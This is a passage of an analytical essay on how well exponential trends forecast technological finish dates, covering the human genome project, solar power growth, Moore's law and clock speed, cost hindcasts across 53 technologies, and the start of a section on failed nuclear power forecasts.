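The 2003 sequence met the project's own standard, which by then covered only the gene-containing part of the genome, although the stated aim in 1990 had been the complete sequence. *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence*, a 1998 paper by the two centers, had already estimated that their methods could deliver 90% to 95% of the genome, and that the rest presented "special problems" and needed separate treatment. The leaders therefore did not narrow the aim at the last minute to claim success. Few people outside the field noticed the omission. As late as 2017, the Genetic Literacy Project's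 *Despite what you’ve heard, human genome is not completely sequenced* quoted Eric Lander, one of the project's leaders, saying that the "finished" sequence was not finished. The geneticist George Church put the missing share at 4% to 9%.

If growth had continued at the yearly rate, the step from 92% to 100% would have taken about six weeks. It took 19 years because the method did not work on the remaining DNA. The laboratories cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 bases and inserted each piece into bacteria, which copied it. They then broke the copies into short fragments, read 500 to 800 bases at a time, and used a computer to join fragments whose ends overlapped. Much of the missing DNA, especially around the centromeres in the middle of the chromosomes, consists of nearly identical repeated sequences. A short read from one repeat matches thousands of places, so the overlaps don't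 show where it belongs or how many repeats there are. Some of this DNA never reached the sequencing machines because, as NHGRI explained when it announced the draft, the bacterial cloning systems did not recover it.

Larger budgets and more machines of the same kind would only have produced more reads that nobody could place. The international Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium solved the problem with machines that read tens of thousands of bases or more at a time, long enough to span the repeats or to include the rare differences between them. It also chose a cell line whose two sets of chromosomes are almost identical, so it did not have to separate the mother's copy from the father's. Its 2022 sequence has 3.055 billion bases, nearly 200 million of them new. A complete Y chromosome followed in 2023.

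The first 92% of the genome was a poor guide to how hard the rest would be to sequence, even though every base counted equally in the total. The missing 8% hardly mattered to most users, since the 2003 sequence contained nearly all the known genes, but it would have mattered a great deal to someone who needed the centromere sequences.

### The cost of a genome since 2001

Sequencing costs kept falling after the project ended. NHGRI has tracked what its sequencing centers spend to produce a human genome's worth of sequence, and the estimates show how uneven a long exponential trend can be.

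| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,700 | $4,200 | 4 years |
| April 2015 to October 2015 | $4,200 | $1,250 | 3 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,250 | $525 | 5 years |

Until 2007 the centers used improved versions of the genome project's method, and sequencing costs fell at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Around the start of 2008 they switched to machines that read millions of fragments in parallel, and costs fell almost a thousandfold in four years. The decline then nearly stopped. During that pause, in January 2015, President Obama exaggerated in a speech how cheap sequencing a person's genome had become, as *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers* pointed out. Newer machines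 brought another sharp drop later that year, followed by a second long slowdown.

The cost halved every 14 months on average over the whole period, but few stretches were close to that average. Someone who extrapolated the five-month halving time from October 2011 would have predicted a genome for about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022, when the actual figure was $525. Prices have fallen further since then. In 2025 the manufacturer Ultima Genomics announced an $80 genome, though that price may leave out the labor, equipment and data processing that NHGRI includes in its estimates.

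## Solar power: growth continued but the finish date moved away

Kurzweil's claims about solar power were dated forecasts, unlike his account of the genome project. The first, in 2008, was close to right about growth, as solar output has risen more than two hundredfold since then. But on current trends, solar power will not match the world's energy use until the early 2040s, rather than in the late 2020s as he forecast. His forecasts started from too high a share of world energy use, and the doubling time has lengthened from about two years to about three.

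### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil sat on a US engineering panel in 2008. Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say* reports the 20-year forecast he made when the panel presented its findings. He updated the forecast in an interview with Feeney (2011) and at a trade show covered by Solar Power World's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts solar industry dominance* (2016).

| Forecast | Claimed share of world energy | Doublings remaining, at two years each | Predicted completion | Actual share of electricity | Actual share of all energy |
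|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 1%, with wind | 10 | 2028 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 2011 | 0.5% | 8, or 10 with growing demand | 2027 to 2031 | 0.29% | 0.04% |
| 2016 | 2% | 6 | 2028 | 1.33% | 0.2% |

The electricity shares are from Pew Research Center's *Fossil fuels still dominate globally, but renewable sources are growing* (2026). The shares of all energy are estimates made by dividing solar output by a world supply of 500 to 550 exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is 278 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 278 billion kilowatt-hours.

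Kurzweil's figures for solar's share of the world's energy appear to be shares of electricity. In 2008 solar and wind together supplied just over 1% of the world's electricity, nearly all of it from wind. In 2016 he also said that solar had supplied 0.5% of the world's energy in 2012, when its share of electricity was 0.43%. But he was predicting when solar would supply all energy, most of which people still use as fuel in engines, boilers and furnaces. By 2016 this mismatch overstated solar's share of energy nearly tenfold. Correcting it adds 3.2 doublings, or more than six years even at his own rate.

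He was more careful about rising demand. In 2011 he added "another couple of doublings" to allow for it, which would cover a fourfold increase. If electricity demand kept growing at its 2025 rate of 2.8% a year, it would rise only 1.7-fold in 20 years.

His growth rate held up well at first. Solar generation rose from 12 TWh in 2008 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *How global energy production is changing in 6 charts* (2026). That is a 234-fold increase. Doubling every two years would have produced a 362-fold increase, so generation is only about 15 months behind the 2008 schedule. The economist Arnold Kling, writing on Econlib (2008), thought that averaging a doubling every two years for 20 years would take great luck. He expected growth to stall if nobody found a scalable technology and to go faster if somebody did. The actual doubling time averaged 2.2 years over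 the 17 years to 2025.

Much of that growth came early, so the later forecasts did worse. Between 2016 and 2025 solar output grew 8.5-fold, while a two-year doubling time implied 23-fold. Applying Kurzweil's rate to the correct 2016 share of electricity would have predicted about 30% by 2025. A straight line at the pace of the previous four years would have given 3.4%. The actual share was 8.8%, so the straight line was somewhat closer, whereas for the genome project it missed by three decades.

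The 2008 panel also expected solar power to compete with fossil fuels on cost within about five years. It did, but it took longer than that. Colvin (2020), in *Solar power is “the new king of electricity”*, credited Kurzweil when the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, found solar consistently cheaper than new coal or gas plants in most countries.

### How the finish date moved

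The table shows what an observer at each of four dates would have predicted from solar's share of electricity and the doubling time over the preceding years, assuming flat demand.

| Data up to | Share of electricity | Recent doubling time | Doublings remaining | Predicted completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.06% | 1.9 years (since 2005) | 10.7 | 2028 |
| 2011 | 0.29% | 1.2 years (since 2008) | 8.4 | 2021 |
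| 2016 | 1.33% | 2.1 years (since 2011) | 6.2 | 2029 |
| 2025 | 8.76% | 2.9 years (since 2016) | 3.5 | 2035 |

Nine years passed between the last two rows, but the predicted wait fell only from 13 years to 10. The 2011 forecast was the worst because it extrapolated a short burst of very fast growth.

The doubling time may no longer be lengthening. It was 3.2 years between 2019 and 2022 and 2.8 years between 2022 and 2025. The energy think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* found that solar output rose by 30% in 2025, its fastest growth in eight years. So far, solar output looks more like it has moved to a slower exponential than like it is approaching its ceiling. The growth in new capacity is less encouraging. PV Tech's *Global solar generation met three-quarters of new power demand in 2025* reports 647 gigawatts (GW) of installations in 2025, only 11% more than the year before.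 For output to keep doubling every 2.9 years, annual installations have to grow by about 27% a year.

The remaining wait depends heavily on the finish line. The next table assumes that the 2.9-year doubling time holds.

| Finish line | Solar's share in 2025 | Doublings remaining | Wait with flat demand | Wait with growing demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity | 8.76% | 3.5 | 10.2 years | 11.5 years |
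| All energy, counting solar's electricity output | 1.7% | 5.9 | 17.1 years | 18.4 years |
| All energy, counting the fuel solar replaces | about 4% | 4.6 | 13.5 years | 14.5 years |

For electricity, the last column uses the 2.8% growth in demand in 2025 reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). For all energy, it uses the 1.7% growth, to just over 600 EJ, reported in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Growing demand adds only about a year because solar grows much faster than demand.

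The two rows for all energy differ because fossil fuels waste much of their energy as heat. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, explain that the usual statistics count the energy in coal or oil before it is burned, but count solar power only as electricity. About two thirds of the world's primary energy, the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion, never does useful work. An economy that ran on electricity would therefore not need to replace all 600 EJ. The last row allows for part of this by counting the fuel a power station would burn to match solar's output, assuming the station converts 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

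Like Kurzweil's forecast, the one in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) projected faster growth than has occurred. In an appendix, the paper extended the historical trend and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. Even on the generous measure, solar would have to grow about fivefold between 2025 and 2027 to reach that share. The appendix did warn that a similar extrapolation for nuclear power in 1980 would have been far too optimistic.

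### Official scenarios that were too low

While Kurzweil was predicting too much solar power, the IEA was publishing scenarios with far too little. Its *World Energy Outlook* for 2009 had solar capacity reaching 244 GW in 2030. A 2020 post by the oil company Shell puts capacity at 230 GW in 2015, so the world passed 244 GW about 14 years early. The scenario implied that the world would install an average of roughly 10 GW a year, and in 2025 it installed more than 60 times that.

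Later editions repeated the error. They raised the starting point to match the newest data, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly level, but installations multiplied. *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of the need to replace solar and wind equipment, states that the agency's scenarios consistently underestimated solar's exponential growth.

The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts but projections of what would follow from policies that governments have adopted or announced. Governments later adopted stronger policies, which explains some of the gap. But prices can fall even when policies stay fixed, and solar panels became 90% cheaper between 2015 and 2024. Anyone who planned around the scenarios would have underestimated solar growth year after year.

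In a hindcast, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, used data up to 2015 to predict solar's share of world electricity in 2023, which was 5.3% in their data. An exponential curve predicted 12%, while a logistic curve predicted 1.5%. The logistic fit put the ceiling too low, as early fits tend to do.

The IEA has since become much more optimistic. Its 2024 outlook projected that solar would become the largest source of electricity by 2033, according to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*. Jakhmola and colleagues found that the agency's main policy scenario now exceeds the 75th percentile of their own projections for solar, so its next error could be an overestimate.

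### Kramer and Haigh's two "laws"

In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of Shell drew on the history of energy technologies to argue in Nature that a new one grows exponentially until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy, a level they called "materiality". After that, it grows roughly in a straight line.

Shell's *Growing pains* (2009), which summarizes their evidence, reports that when things went well, new energy technologies took about 30 years to get from the first pilot plants to 1%. They grew by an average of 26% a year, doubling every three years and growing tenfold per decade. Slides on the laws, published by the National Academies, give two reasons why growth then becomes linear: industry avoids building too many factories, and owners are reluctant to retire equipment that still works.

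The climate researcher Glen Peters disputed the second law in a 2020 Twitter thread that Shell quotes. Using a longer record, he argued that the older energy sources, except nuclear power, had kept growing exponentially after they became material, but more slowly because they crowded one another out. On his account, renewables can keep growing exponentially if they displace fossil fuels, and there is probably no physical reason they could not reach 100%.

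Shell's reply used a simple model of panel factories. If solar grew exponentially until it met world energy demand in 2040, the world would then have about 120,000 GW of panels and factories able to make 18,000 GW a year. If panels last 35 years, replacing old ones would take only about 3,400 GW a year, so more than three quarters of the factories would sit idle. Investors would anticipate this and stop building factories well before 2040. In Shell's alternative scenario, production levels off at around 3,000 GW a year, growth is mostly linear, and solar meets demand 30 years later.

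The argument gives a good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but it doesn't show that the slowdown would start at 1%. Installations in 2025 were about a fifth of Shell's 3,000 GW plateau, so they could double twice more before reaching it.

Solar has now passed the threshold, and the second law has failed so far. Solar reached 1% of world energy in 2023, counted by its electricity output. If output had kept growing by 331 TWh a year, as it did in 2023, it would have reached about 2,330 TWh in 2025. It actually reached 2,778 TWh, though two years is a short test. If solar is credited with the fuel it replaces, it crossed the threshold in about 2019, and linear growth from then would have brought output to about 1,430 TWh in 2025, roughly half the actual amount. Solar grew by 26% a year over those six years, the rate that Kramer and Haigh had found for technologies below the threshold.

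### Growth curves in individual countries

World totals can hide slowdowns, because growth in new markets offsets slowing growth in mature ones. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues therefore fitted S-curves to individual countries. They studied the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95% of the world's electricity.

Most countries where wind or solar had taken off were already past the inflection point. *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' own account of the work, from the Breakthrough Institute, puts the average peak growth rate for solar at 0.6% of a country's total electricity supply per year. Chile had the fastest solar growth, at 1.8%, and Japan led the large countries at 1.1%. Countries that started later did not grow faster, even though panels had become cheaper. The researchers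 suggested that whatever had delayed solar power in those countries, such as weak institutions or subsidies for fossil fuels, also slowed its growth once it arrived.

Global solar growth has since exceeded these peaks, which had seemed to limit how fast the whole world could go. Solar's share of global electricity rose by 0.9 percentage points in 2022, 1.0 in 2023, 1.3 in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025. The 2025 increase matched Chile's record. A single year's increase is noisier than the peak of a fitted curve, but the world exceeded the large-country maximum of 1.1 points in both 2024 and 2025.

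Jakhmola and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2021 study, revised the method. They found that growth in many countries comes in pulses, often set off by a change in policy, so an apparent inflection point may be only a pause. They simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries following S-curves with one or two pulses, and trained a statistical model to infer the global outcome from early national data. Given real data up to 2015, the model predicted a solar share of 4.8% for 2023, much closer to the actual 5.3% than the prediction from either simple curve.

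Its central projection is that solar will supply 12.3% of the world's electricity in 2030, 19.6% in 2040 and 20.8% in 2050. The range for 2050 is wide, with a one-in-four chance of more than 28.9% and a one-in-twenty chance of more than 46.5%. Even 46.5% is less than half the share that extrapolating the doublings gives for the mid-2030s.

The share in 2030 will be an early test, because the methods already disagree widely about it.

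| Assumption from 2025 | Solar's share of electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Central projection of Jakhmola and colleagues | 12.3% |
| Same gain every year as in 2025 | 17.9% |
| Output doubles every 2.9 years, demand grows 2.8% a year | 25% |

Solar would match the central projection only if its growth slowed abruptly to 0.7 points a year, well under half its 2025 gain. The projection probably looks low partly because most of the data behind it predates solar's two strongest years. The middle row is close to the model's 95th percentile of 18.1%.

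### Obstacles that grow with solar's share

An electricity system built for other sources can absorb solar power at a 1% share, but larger shares cause problems because solar output is concentrated around midday. A region's panels produce about five times as much at noon on a clear day as they do on average over the year. When solar supplies a fifth of the region's annual electricity, its midday output can therefore equal the region's entire average demand. Additional panels then produce mostly when there is already enough power, so midday prices fall and grid operators sometimes have to switch panels off. This makes the next doubling worth less than the last to the people paying for it.

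Batteries move some of the surplus to the evening. Ember reports that battery costs fell by 20% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, and that the world installed about 250 gigawatt-hours of storage in 2025, 46% more than the year before. Charged once a day, those batteries could shift 14% of that year's new solar output away from midday. Chile and Australia installed enough to shift more than half of theirs. If storage keeps growing faster than solar, the midday surplus may delay solar growth in sunny countries without stopping it. Winter is a harder problem far from the equator, because a battery that stores summer power for winter completes one cycle a year instead of 365, so each unit of electricity it delivers costs far more.

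Power lines and mines cannot double every three years. Sprecher and Kleijn (2021), in *Tackling material constraints on the exponential growth of the energy transition*, estimate that opening a new mine takes 5 to 15 years, long enough for solar to double about two to five times at its present rate. Upgrading a national grid takes decades. They also warn that shortages appear in unexpected places, such as the balsa wood in some wind turbine blades. *Beyond 2050* adds that developers use up the best sites first.

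Existing power plants may be the largest obstacle. So far, solar has grown mainly by supplying new demand. In 2025 electricity demand rose by 849 TWh and solar output by 636 TWh, and solar and wind together covered 99% of the increase in demand. Fossil generation fell by only 0.2%. Another two years of 30% growth would bring solar's annual increase to nearly 1,100 TWh, more than demand is likely to add, so solar would have to take sales from existing plants. Being cheaper than a new coal plant would not be enough, because the owners of existing plants have already paid for construction and will keep operating as long as the price of electricity covers fuel and upkeep.

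Electricity provides only about 22% of the energy that reaches final users, according to Evans and Nam. Solar panels can supply much of the rest only after people replace their cars, boilers and industrial furnaces with electric ones, and many of those machines last for decades.

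## Transistors and other technologies: how far ahead a steady trend can be projected

The number of transistors on a computer chip has grown exponentially for about half a century, far longer than solar power kept to any one doubling time. The clock speed of processors made in the same factories rose almost as steadily until the mid-2000s, then stopped rising. Two cases are too few to show how far ahead a steady trend is usually reliable, so researchers have also run hindcasts on dozens of technologies and measured how fast the errors grow as the forecasts reach further ahead.

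### Moore's forecast and his revision

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, until manufacturing defects began to ruin too many chips, so at any time there was a number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five such numbers from 1959 to 1964. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he put the current number at 50, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The current number was 0.08% of that target, with 10.3 doublings remaining.

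Moore also had evidence, independent of the five data points, that the limit on components per chip was well above 65,000. Existing methods could already fit a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He also saw no fundamental obstacle to making nearly every chip work, and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed".

The forecast came true, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) Moore reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year. The record was less smooth than his 1975 graph. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, points out that the graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because the products of those years fell below the line. Moore was plotting the most complex chips that factories could make economically, and designers had not yet found uses for that many components.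 The chip that met the target in 1975 was a charge-coupled device, a new kind of memory that later failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. Moore also had inside knowledge, since the last point on his 1965 graph was a chip that Fairchild had not yet released.

In 1975 Moore divided the growth since 1959 into its causes.

| Cause of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
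| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| Better use of the chip's area | about 100-fold | 6.6 |
| All three together | about 65,000-fold | 16 |

Better use of the area had contributed the most, but designers had already filled most of the empty space, and Moore thought they could gain at most another factor of four. He saw no reason for the other two trends to slow. On their own, they had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

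Moore was right about the new rate but wrong about when it would begin. Mollick reports that the slowdown came almost at once, because the charge-coupled memories failed, so chips had fewer components than Moore had predicted. The two-year doubling then lasted. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, calculated a doubling time of 1.96 years for Intel's main processors, from the first in 1971 to the Pentium 4 of 2000.

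If the count had kept doubling every year from 65,000 in 1975, it would have reached 67 million by 1985. At the revised rate of one doubling every two years, it would have reached 2.1 million. A forecaster who extended the earlier 16-year trend would therefore have been too high by a factor of 32 within a decade. Moore avoided that error because he looked at what was producing the growth.

This trend had no point at which it would be complete. The 65,000 components were a level for a particular year, and the industry went on to make chips with billions of transistors. The trend therefore shows that a doubling time can last for decades, but because it had no endpoint, it cannot show whether the last part of a task will be harder than the rest, as it was for the genome.

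### Why the count kept doubling

The steady growth required a steep rise in research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculated how many researchers more than thirty chip and equipment companies could have hired by dividing the companies' total research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. That number doubled about every ten years between 1971 and 2014. Even on their most conservative measure, research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, fell by a factor of eight.

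A doubling every two years is a growth rate of 35% a year. A research workforce the size of 1971's, working at 2014 productivity, would have produced growth of only about 2% a year, or a doubling every 36 years. The transistor trend therefore depended on exponential growth in research spending, which a forecaster in 1971 would also have had to expect to continue.

Companies kept spending partly because the trend had become a plan. *The real cost of sequencing* notes that the industry used "Moore's law", as the two-year doubling became known, to schedule its research. Shared roadmaps set out this schedule explicitly. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, describes the 2001 edition of one such roadmap, which had more than 800 contributors from industry associations in Japan, Taiwan, Europe, the United States and Korea. It listed, year by year, what the makers of lithography machines, packaging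 and test equipment would have to deliver. They had to coordinate because a machine that can print finer lines is of little use until the other equipment is ready. The contributors used the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet, which showed companies where they had to spend research money.

Companies that strayed from the schedule lost out to competitors. Mollick describes the race to sell 64-kilobit memory chips, which arrived around 1980. Most American manufacturers tried to use advanced techniques that would also serve the next generation, and ran into delays. Their Japanese rivals improved an existing design, reached the market almost two years earlier and took control of it. Companies that tried to skip ahead risked being late, and late companies had to sell at prices that had already fallen.

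### Clock speed: a trend that stopped

A processor's clock speed is measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of cycles per second. Gelsinger reported that it rose 50-fold during the 1990s, doubling every 1.8 years. Earlier forecasts had been too low. In 1989 Intel extrapolated 20 years of data and predicted that processors in 2000 would run at just over 0.25 GHz. By 2001 the figure in the industry roadmap was 1.7 GHz.

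In February 2001 Gelsinger predicted that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz, which implied a slower rise in clock speed than in the 1990s. Chips reached a billion transistors on schedule, but clock speed fell short by a factor of at least four. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that clock speeds had stalled and that a 4.7 GHz IBM processor was probably an exception.

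Intel's plans show how suddenly the trend ended. In spring 2002, according to AnandTech, Intel said the Pentium 4's design could reach "the 10 GHz space". In May 2004 it canceled the chip's planned successor. According to TechSpot, a test version had reportedly needed 150 watts at 2.8 GHz, compared with about 84 for a Pentium 4 at the same speed. That October, Intel gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4 and turned to chips with two processor cores (Singer, 2004, *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*).

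The obstacle was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In the ideal case, each new generation shrinks both the transistor's dimensions and its voltage to 0.7 times their previous values. The capacitance also falls to 0.7, and V² falls by about half. If clock speed rises 1.4-fold, each transistor then uses about half as much power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square centimeter stays the same. Moore relied on this in 1965 when he argued that smaller circuits could run faster without producing more heat per unit area.

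By 2001 voltages were no longer falling fast enough to stop heat per square centimeter from rising. According to Kahng's slides, voltage fell to 0.85 times its previous value each generation, while designers had been doubling the clock speed. At those rates, heat per square centimeter doubles every generation. Lowering the voltage further would have made transistors leak more current while switched off, and the 2001 roadmap projected a thousandfold increase in leakage by 2016 for the fastest chips. Designers could still add transistors without raising the clock speed, and use them for extra cores.

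Gelsinger predicted clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz, and in the same paper he warned that power consumption would become too high for any practical use if existing trends continued. He recommended several of the remedies that the industry later adopted, including multiple cores, but kept his clock speed forecast.

The roadmap did not prevent the failure either. It projected 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016, even though Kahng warned in his slides that clock speed could no longer double with each generation. Shared targets help an industry overcome obstacles that engineers know how to remove, but they don't change how much heat a chip produces. Some readers then treated the projections as data. Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* runs from 1976 to 2016, but all its points from 2001 onward come from the 2002 update of the roadmap.

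### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond set out to measure the errors that come from simply extending a trend. They collected price and cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to polyester and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. They then ran hindcasts from every date with enough earlier data.

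Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. An ordinary trend line assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk they do not, because each year's change starts from wherever the last one ended. The forecast takes the latest cost and adds the average yearly change for every year ahead. If m is the number of past yearly changes in the data and τ is the number of years ahead, the standard error of the forecast is

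K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift, which is hard to estimate from a short record. The two terms are equal when τ = m, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, the drift term is larger, and the error grows almost in proportion to τ.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. Good and bad years each tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less often than the simple model assumes. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for this persistence. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones closely at distances from 3 to 20 years and were slightly too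 small at one and two years. The distribution of the errors also had the predicted shape.

The model does well with one parameter shared by 53 technologies, but Farmer and Lafond chose its value to fit the errors they were explaining. When they estimated the persistence directly from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, and that value predicted errors that were too small. The higher fitted value may therefore be making up for something the model leaves out, such as lasting changes in a technology's trend.

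Forecast errors kept shrinking as the records used grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, so old data were still informative. In forecasts of more than 11 years, progress tended to be slower than predicted, although few records are long enough to test this well.

### From an error in cost to an error in years

For a finish date, the useful measure of error is how many years early or late a technology will be. This equals the error in the logarithm of the cost divided by its yearly drift.

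For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of 0.10 a year in the logarithm of the price and a K of 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead, the basic formula gives an error of 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54. Allowing for persistence raises this to 0.73, which means the price could easily be twice or half the forecast. At 0.10 a year, an error of 0.73 equals 7.3 years of progress, so a ten-year forecast could easily be about seven years out.

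Transistor prices fell much faster, by 0.50 a year, with a K of 0.24. The same calculation gives an error of 1.15 after ten years, a factor of 3.2. This error is larger in price but equals only 2.3 years of progress. The table shows the standard error in years for both technologies, including persistence, and what it would be if the forecaster had only five yearly changes to estimate the drift.

| Technology and data | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
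|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, 37 yearly changes | ±1.5 years | ±2.3 years | ±3.6 years |
| Transistors, 5 yearly changes | ±1.9 years | ±3.4 years | ±6.3 years |
| Solar modules, 33 yearly changes | ±4.7 years | ±7.3 years | ±11.6 years |
| Solar modules, 5 yearly changes | ±6.1 years | ±10.7 years | ±19.6 years |

How far ahead a trend can usefully be projected therefore depends on its speed relative to its noise. A hundredfold fall in cost, equivalent to going from 1% to 100%, takes 9.2 years at the transistor's pace, with a standard error of 2.2 years. For solar modules it takes 46 years, with a standard error of more than 20 years, which is far longer than any period the hindcasts tested.

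The second row comes closest to Moore's position in 1965, when he forecast ten years ahead from five data points. If component counts were as noisy as transistor prices, he could have expected his forecast to be off by three or four years. He was probably accurate partly because of luck and partly because of his inside knowledge.

Later solar module prices also test the model. A fall of 0.10 a year would have made modules 59% cheaper between 2015 and 2024, but they became 90% cheaper. The difference is about two standard errors, so under the model the fall was unusually fast but not impossible.

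The formula can also be applied to clock speed, although Farmer and Lafond did not study it. Extending the 50-fold growth of the 1990s from 1.7 GHz in 2001 gives 57 GHz in 2010. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are also noisier, with K at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. With ten years of data, that makes the standard error a factor of 5.7, for a range of 10 to about 320 GHz. The 4.7 GHz processor is about 1.4 standard errors below the forecast, and under the model, a shortfall that large has about an 8% chance. So a forecaster who took this error into account would not have been badly surprised when clock speed stopped rising. But the range is too wide to have helped a processor designer much, and the heat calculation was much more informative.

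### Forecasts from cumulative production

A rival method predicts costs from production instead of time. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If he was right, a forecaster would need to estimate how quickly production will grow, because costs would stop falling if production stopped.

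*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws with hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with a simple exponential trend in time.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies using the random-walk method. They gave the production-based forecasts the true future production, a large advantage that no real forecaster would have. Those forecasts were still only slightly better than the time-based ones, and the two methods usually made errors of similar size in the same direction.

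Extrapolating prices over time usually gives much the same forecast as extrapolating them against cumulative production, because production usually grows exponentially. In the solar data that Lafond and colleagues used, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of the price fell by 0.380 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying these gives a yearly fall of 0.121 in the logarithm of the price, exactly the rate found by plotting price against time. Cumulative production is also much smoother than yearly production, because one good or bad year hardly changes the total. The two methods make different predictions only when the growth of production changes sharply, and there are too few such changes in the historical records to determine which method is better.

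The tie is therefore weak evidence that the passage of time alone lowers costs. If production slowed, a time trend would still predict the same yearly fall in cost, while Wright's law would predict a slower one. It isn't certain which would be right, because cause and effect may run in both directions. Production lowers costs, but lower prices also increase sales and therefore production.

### What the technology records leave out

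Nearly all these records measure costs, and a cost can always halve again. The doubling argument usually concerns a quantity with a ceiling, such as a share of the electricity supply, but the random walk model doesn't include a ceiling. Farmer and Lafond also suspected that production departs from exponential growth more often than costs do. Their error ranges are therefore probably too narrow for forecasts of total installed capacity.

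The records also contain few trends as fast as those used in doubling arguments. Only five of the 53 technologies halved in cost in less than two years: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing, which had the noisiest data in the set. The next fastest, polyester fiber, took almost six years. About three quarters of the technologies are chemicals, many of them made from petroleum. Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis raised petroleum prices.

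The choice of technologies probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the complete records showed no significant improvement. The 13 included crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. In the 1950s, for example, nuclear and solar power were both promising new sources of electricity, but the test includes only solar.

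A more serious gap is that the database's records come from published studies, which Lafond and colleagues acknowledge are not a representative sample. Researchers are more likely to study a product that companies kept making and improving. The hindcasts also needed at least seven years of data, six to make a forecast and one to check it, so a technology that grew quickly for five years and then disappeared could not have counted against the method.

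## Cases where early exponential growth did not reach the expected end

Nuclear power, fusion, Wikipedia and driverless cars all had early figures that rose exponentially, or close to it. People made forecasts with specific dates for nuclear power and driverless cars, and those forecasts failed. The early trends in fusion and Wikipedia stopped, but there is no well-documented forecast of when either would finish.

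### Nuclear power

World nuclear capacity rose from 7.1 GW in 1965 to about 92 GW in 1975, according to Goodman and Krymm's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) article, *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. That is a doubling every 2.7 years. Governments and the IAEA expected growth to continue for the rest of the century.

| Forecast for 2000 | Made in | Forecast capacity | Actual capacity | Forecast divided by actual |
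|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | 1972 | 1,200 GW | 98 GW | 12 |
| World, by the AEC | 1974 | 2,450 to 3,950 GW | about 360 GW | 7 to 11 |
| World, by the IAEA | 1974 | 3,600 GW | about 360 GW | 10 |
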